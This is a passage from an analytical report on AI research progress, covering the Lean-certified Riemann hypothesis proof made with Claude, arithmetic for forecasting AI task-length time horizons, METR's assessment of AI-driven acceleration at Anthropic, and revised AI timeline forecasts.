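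A day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, endorsed a statement certifying the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the reviewers ran several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an invalid argument. They also checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

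Lean's kernel can accept a file that doesn't prove what its title claims. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a guide to such proofs from the company noze, describes three ways this can happen. The file may add an axiom that assumes what it ought to prove. It may contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Software can easily find both. The third is that the statement in the file may not be the famous conjecture, which is harder to rule out because a person has to read the statement to check. For example, a file on the Riemann hypothesis might cover only the zeros up to a certain height. Lean would accept the proof, but people have long been able to confirm statements like that by direct calculation.

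Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, so reviewers did not have to rely on one written by Alpöge or Claude. They confirmed that the new theorem matched the intended one and determined how far it extends. Alpöge had also announced a proof of the generalised hypothesis. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann*, a French press account, notes that the checked version covers only one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

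Lean also helps explain how such a long argument could succeed. If Claude had got 99.99% of the lines right at the first attempt, about 1,700 of the 17 million would still have been wrong, and a single one could invalidate the whole proof. Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow, so the model can repair it before anything else depends on it. In the earlier calculation of how errors accumulate, this corresponds to a chance of noticing a logical mistake that is close to 100%. However, Lean can't detect a hopeless approach, because every step in one can be valid.

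Mathematicians still have to work out what the proof's new ideas are and whether they are useful elsewhere. Alpöge later said that the widely reported length of 250,000 pages for the written proof was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has checked the 76,000-line version and is writing an account of the proof for human readers with the help of three AI systems. His second draft is 265 pages long and still has gaps. The Clay institute requires publication and two years of scrutiny, and its president said that it had not decided what to do about the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

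### Where the advantage came from

The cases differ in the sense in which they exceed humans, and in how much of the work people did.

| Case | Sense of exceeding humans | What people contributed | Likeliest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, two hours | Better quality in equal time | The problem and the score | Many quick attempts |
| NanoGPT speedrun, small budgets | Same quality at lower cost | The problem, the score and the starting record | Cheap small changes |
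| Zeros of the zeta function | A result no human had reached | The original problem and encouragement | Breadth, after many failed ideas |
| Navier–Stokes | A result no human had reached | The choice of problems and the scale, helped by a rumour | Parallel work |
| Riemann hypothesis | A result no human had reached, by a human and a model together | The first idea and the direction | Breadth and a long chain of ideas |

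None of the rows is a clear example of a model working alone on a long serial task. The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents finished in 88 hours, doing a combined 880,000 hours of work that would have taken one agent at the same speed about 100 years. No chain of dependent steps in that run can have taken longer than 88 hours, which at 100 tokens a second is at most 32 million of the 130 billion tokens. That is still very long compared with the chains in the forced-thinking experiments, but the work evidently divided well among agents.

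The Riemann proof is better evidence of long serial work, though its 17 million lines overstate how much of the work was serial. The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese press account. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Separate agents could have built many of those tools in parallel. But the ideas had to come in order. Alpöge had to understand the simplified problem before he could find the right version of the full one, and Claude needed that version before it could ask how long the chain of transformations should be. Alpöge took part throughout, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have kept to one line of research for six weeks without him.

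Shortening the proof may be a better test of whether Claude can work with a long argument as a whole. Volunteers used automatic tools to delete code that the final theorem didn't use, but this removed only about 8%, and the shortened version wouldn't compile. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude expand the nested definitions into one long argument, simplify it across the boundaries between files, and divide it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code for the 76,000-line version, while the people mainly gave directions and suggestions. Lean could confirm after every change that the theorem still held, and the line count showed whether the proof was getting shorter. The two-week study of duplicate documents has no equivalent of either check.

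## Forecasts for tasks of months and years

None of these results shows a model working alone for months on a serial project. Most forecasts of when one will do so extend a trend from shorter tasks, and their accuracy depends on whether that trend continues at task lengths nobody has measured.

### From a working week to a working year

A forecast based on time horizons needs a starting length, a doubling time and a target length:

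months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was forty hours. Reaching 2,000 hours, about one working year, would require a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. This would take 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or just over three years at METR's 2025 estimate of seven months.

The table repeats the calculation from the shorter horizons that OpenAI's October success rates implied.

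| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR, 50% success) | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI, 50% success) | 9.8 | September 2029 | July 2032 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI, 80% success) | 12.9 | August 2030 | April 2034 |

The choice of measure changes the date by more than two years at the faster rate and by more than four at the slower one. Even the last row may be optimistic, because OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October. At that pace, the horizon would need two decades or more, although the estimate of the pace is very rough. The rows also count hours differently. If OpenAI's researchers work three times as fast as the newcomers whose work METR times, 2,000 of their hours equal 6,000 of METR's.

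It is also unclear what task length the forecasts should target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an *Automated Coder*, or whether any finite horizon does. An Automated Coder is an AI that the leading AI company would keep for coding if it had to choose between the AI and its human software engineers. Raising the target from one year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. But if the job includes work that no benchmark task contains, the formula can't give a date.

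### Whether the doubling time will hold

To go from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, an agent has to learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes. Going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks may require almost no new skills, since anyone who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills for a longer one. If developers add skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the time horizon would come sooner than the last, so the horizon would grow faster than exponentially.

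The earlier formula for accumulating errors shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent leaves a lasting mistake on 1% of its steps, and developers lower that rate by 0.2 percentage points every six months. The agent's horizon, the number of steps it has even odds of completing, rises from 69 to 86, 115, 173 and then 346. The next improvement eliminates the mistakes, and the horizon becomes infinite. If developers instead halve the error rate every six months, the horizon only doubles each time. Real error rates won't reach zero, but the horizon could still rise very steeply as they approach it.

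A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference over many doublings. With a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the forty-hour horizon would reach a working year in 20 months. If each doubling after the first took 10% less time than the one before, it would take 16 months, and if each took 10% more, it would take 26. Starting from OpenAI's 2.2 hours, it would take 35 months with a constant doubling time, 23 with shrinking doubling times and 56 with lengthening ones.

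Growth in METR's time-horizon series has sped up, from one doubling every 196 days since 2019 to one every 89 days since 2024. This could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, or a single change from one steady rate to another. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's January 2026 task suite, estimates that the rate rose from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to about tenfold afterward. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

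If a developer uses 99 units of computation for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning, a fiftyfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 100 to 149. Another fiftyfold increase would raise it to about 2,600. If much of the recent progress came from the first kind of increase, developers can't repeat it without using far more computation. But METR's latest doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared in its results by November 2026.

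Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training computation and human labour to slow. They helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing and staff or for AI's help with research.

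Training directly on year-long tasks would be extremely slow. If an agent uses 2.4 million tokens on a forty-hour task, as in the earlier comparison of training budgets, it would use 120 million on a 2,000-hour task. At 100 tokens per second, one attempt would take 14 days, and 1,000 sequential rounds of training would take 38 years. Developers will therefore need skills learned on shorter tasks to carry over to longer ones.

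They will also have trouble telling whether this has worked. At METR's rate of at least $50 an hour, timing one person on one year-long task would take a year and cost at least $100,000. Much of the work at that length, such as choosing a new research direction, has no automatic check.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could shorten the doubling time by speeding up the research that improves AI. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

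METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine press account, reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

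The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

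When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone could be the better guide to real progress.

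Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

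The self-reports could still be compatible with a modest acceleration of the company as a whole. If staff did 45% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law the company would work 1.7 times as fast overall. METR's figures imply about the same contribution from AI, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7.

METR saw no important limit on algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more information. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold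 for automated research.

Anthropic's redactions cover most of the key evidence. METR reports that the company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to avoid showing rivals how to move faster.

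### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the acceleration to greater inputs. A company with more researchers, more data and more processors for experiments could progress faster even if its models contributed nothing to the research. METR is confident only that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't tell from METR's report how much each of the other inputs contributed.

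In an assessment that uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR argues that because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, a clear acceleration would probably require a notable increase in some other input. METR thinks this input is mostly AI labour. This matters for forecasts because better models can supply more AI labour, which can then produce better models, whereas an acceleration bought with hiring and hardware ends when the spending stops growing fast enough.

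The index is another weak point. It concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so progress on judgment may have sped up less. Gaining twice as many points a year also need not mean gaining twice as much useful ability, because the points have no natural unit. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive by comparison.

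Some errors could be in the opposite direction. According to the same translation, METR may have given too little weight to signs that certain growth rates had recently risen again, or to evidence that the index sometimes grows more slowly than models' practical effects. The broad conclusion that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up seems fairly sound, but AI's share of that speedup and the effect on work that is hard to check are much less certain.

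### Current forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's assessment the largest single reason for the change. All of them now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028.

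None of the methods in the table extends a time horizon. Several depend on *research taste*, the project's term for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
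| Growth in AI's speed-up of software research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because most of the methods use figures from Anthropic or from METR's assessment of it. The February date is especially fragile. Before the assessment, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November. The group kept only the runs that match that acceleration, a small set in which progress was already unusually fast. When the group also required a smaller acceleration in May, the model gave a later date. The group had not settled why the original model was wrong.

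The group's forecasts have changed considerably. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, a lesser milestone than SAR, was late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it up to mid-2028. In August he gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029.

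Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In an earlier post on METR's assessment, he wrote that people who made large revisions had mostly failed to take the companies' own statements seriously. He added that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

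OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target falls short of SAR, since The Indian Express describes a model that can further progress on deep learning and alignment without making human researchers unnecessary. How ambitious the target looks depends on which tasks are used to measure progress. On METR's tasks, a forty-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 1,280 hours by then, or about eight months of work. On OpenAI's tasks, a 2.2-hour horizon that doubles every five months would reach only 23 hours, or about three working days.

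Naam writes that influential forecasts have AI completing, by 2027, tasks that take people years, but he argues that company records show much slower progress. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success on its own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

### What a year-long task requires

These forecasts differ most in what they imply about going from week-long to year-long tasks. If a year-long project consists mostly of more steps like those in METR's suite, models that keep getting more reliable should manage one when the trend predicts, or sooner. But such a project may depend on skills that short, well-specified tasks barely use, such as abandoning a failing line of work, learning a new field partway through or working with other people. In that case, models could reach a 2,000-hour horizon in 2028 and still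 be unable to run a laboratory's year-long project.

The AI Futures Project assumes that judgment will keep improving along with other abilities. In the median run of its restricted model, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, which stopped exploring after a few hours, or with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgment, but the published evidence doesn't show that they do.

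Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records suggests instead that a long horizon on a benchmark leaves out much of what professionals do. If so, the rows of the first table that start from OpenAI's records are the better guide, and they give dates between 2029 and 2034 for a horizon of one working year. Even those dates assume that horizons in real work will grow as fast as they have on METR's benchmark.

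OpenAI's records could soon help decide between these views. If progress on METR's tasks carries over fully to messier work, the company's 50% horizon should grow from 2.2 hours to about 22 hours by October 2027. If it instead keeps doubling every five months, as it has in the company's recent figures, it would reach about 12 hours by then.
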